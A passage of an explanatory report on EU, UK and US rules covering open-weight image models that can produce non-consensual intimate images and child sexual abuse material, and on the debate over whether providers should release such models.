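The European Union has moved to ban some of these tools. According to Bouchaud and Semenzin, an amendment to the EU's AI Act prohibits AI systems that are designed to create intimate or sexual content without consent, or that lack reasonable safeguards against it. The amendment also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The European Parliament gave its final approval on 16 June 2026, but the Council of the EU still had to adopt the amendment formally when Bouchaud and Semenzin published their report in July. The ban was due to apply from 2 December 2026.

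The ban targets companies that offer such systems in the EU, and the AI Act's exemption for open-source software doesn't extend to prohibited practices. But the Act distinguishes between a model and a system, and weights become part of a system when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. A Space that digitally undresses people is a system in this sense, so its publisher is an obvious target. It is much less clear whether a provider that publishes only the weights has also put a system on the market. Courts or regulators will also have to decide whether a filter that any user can delete counts as a reasonable safeguard.

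Bouchaud and Semenzin write that the ban also targets users who create such pictures. But the AI Act exempts people who use a system for purely personal purposes from its duties for users, so criminal law may be more relevant to them. EU Directive 2024/1385 gives member states until June 2027 to make it a crime to produce or alter sexually explicit material that appears to show a real person and then make it available to the public without that person's consent. The rule doesn't cover someone who makes a picture and shows it to nobody. EU law generally doesn't hold hosts liable for illegal material that users upload unless the hosts know about it and fail to act, so takedown requests carry some legal weight.

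In the UK, it is already a crime to make or distribute realistic computer-generated pictures of child sexual abuse, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence to create intimate pictures of adults without their consent. These laws apply to the person who makes the pictures, but the Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, also targets the models. It would criminalise making, adapting, possessing or supplying an image generator made or adapted for producing child sexual abuse material. This would cover someone who trains a LoRA for that purpose, and potentially a person or platform that supplies it. It would not normally cover the provider of a general-purpose model, because the provider built it for other uses. Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* reports that the UK has also taken steps to ban apps that undress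 people.

US law on child sexual abuse material applies to anyone who generates it, including researchers and providers who only want to test a model. The main federal law on intimate pictures more broadly, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish such pictures of an identifiable person without consent, including computer-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove reported pictures within 48 hours. The removal duty applies to pictures, so it doesn't require a host to delete the LoRA that produced them, and neither of the Act's rules addresses the provider who released the original weights.

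The European ban comes closest to regulating a provider's decision to release a model, while the British and American rules mostly apply to what people do with it later. All of these rules are hard to enforce against individuals, because someone who alters a model at home leaves little evidence until a picture or file appears elsewhere.

### Should providers release such models at all?

Black Forest Labs calls open research and development "the bedrock for competition, innovation, and security in AI". It argues that developers build tools the company couldn't have imagined and published models speed up the discovery of new techniques. Casper and colleagues add that openness spreads power and lets outsiders examine a model without the provider's permission. The study of resurgence, for example, depends on such access. Running a model locally also keeps people's photographs private.

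Critics who oppose open release because of this kind of harm point out that the people in the pictures don't get these benefits and never agreed to the risk. Wagner and Cetinić describe copying someone's likeness as a severe violation of that person's dignity and right to self-determination, and stress that the consequences can include suicide. The volume of material is also growing. Suriyakumar and colleagues cite the US clearing house for such cases, which received 4,700 reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse material in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. The press release gives more than 1.5 million for 2025. Because these are counts of reports, changes in how companies search and report may explain part of the increase. Still, few critics would accept even the 2024 level in exchange for open research.

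The two sides also disagree about who is responsible. According to Transformer, executives of Hugging Face wrote about deepfake pornography that "responsibility lies with society as a whole". An AI Forensics researcher, quoted in Senator Hassan's letter, replied in effect that a company without "the means or will to moderate" such tools should still answer for their predictable results. The second position seems more reasonable for a Space that runs on the company's own machines, because only the company can switch it off. It is less convincing for a file someone downloaded years ago.

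Providers can argue that one more release makes little difference if equally capable models are already available. Black Forest Labs had Cinder test its competitors' models to estimate the additional risk from its own. If a new model produces forbidden pictures far less readily than existing ones, someone who wants such pictures gains little from it. But every provider can make this argument by pointing to the others. The argument also holds only if the new model, once fine-tuned, wouldn't make abuse easier or more convincing than existing models do, which Cinder's tests didn't measure.

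Most of the benefits of open release don't depend on the disputed concepts. A model that can't undress people is just as useful to a furniture designer and almost as useful to a researcher. The practical objection to removing these concepts is that doing so also affects other capabilities, and users can add the concepts back. Excluding nudity would also affect artists and medical illustrators. Supporters of open release consider this too much to lose for a safeguard that determined users can undo. Critics reply that many users aren't determined, and the Spaces that undressed people in response to one sentence support this point.

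Wagner and Cetinić recommend better moderation, checks on the information supplied with shared models, and training tools that don't add sexual tags by default. They don't call for an end to open models, but they warn that governments may impose stricter limits if the open-source community doesn't address these problems.
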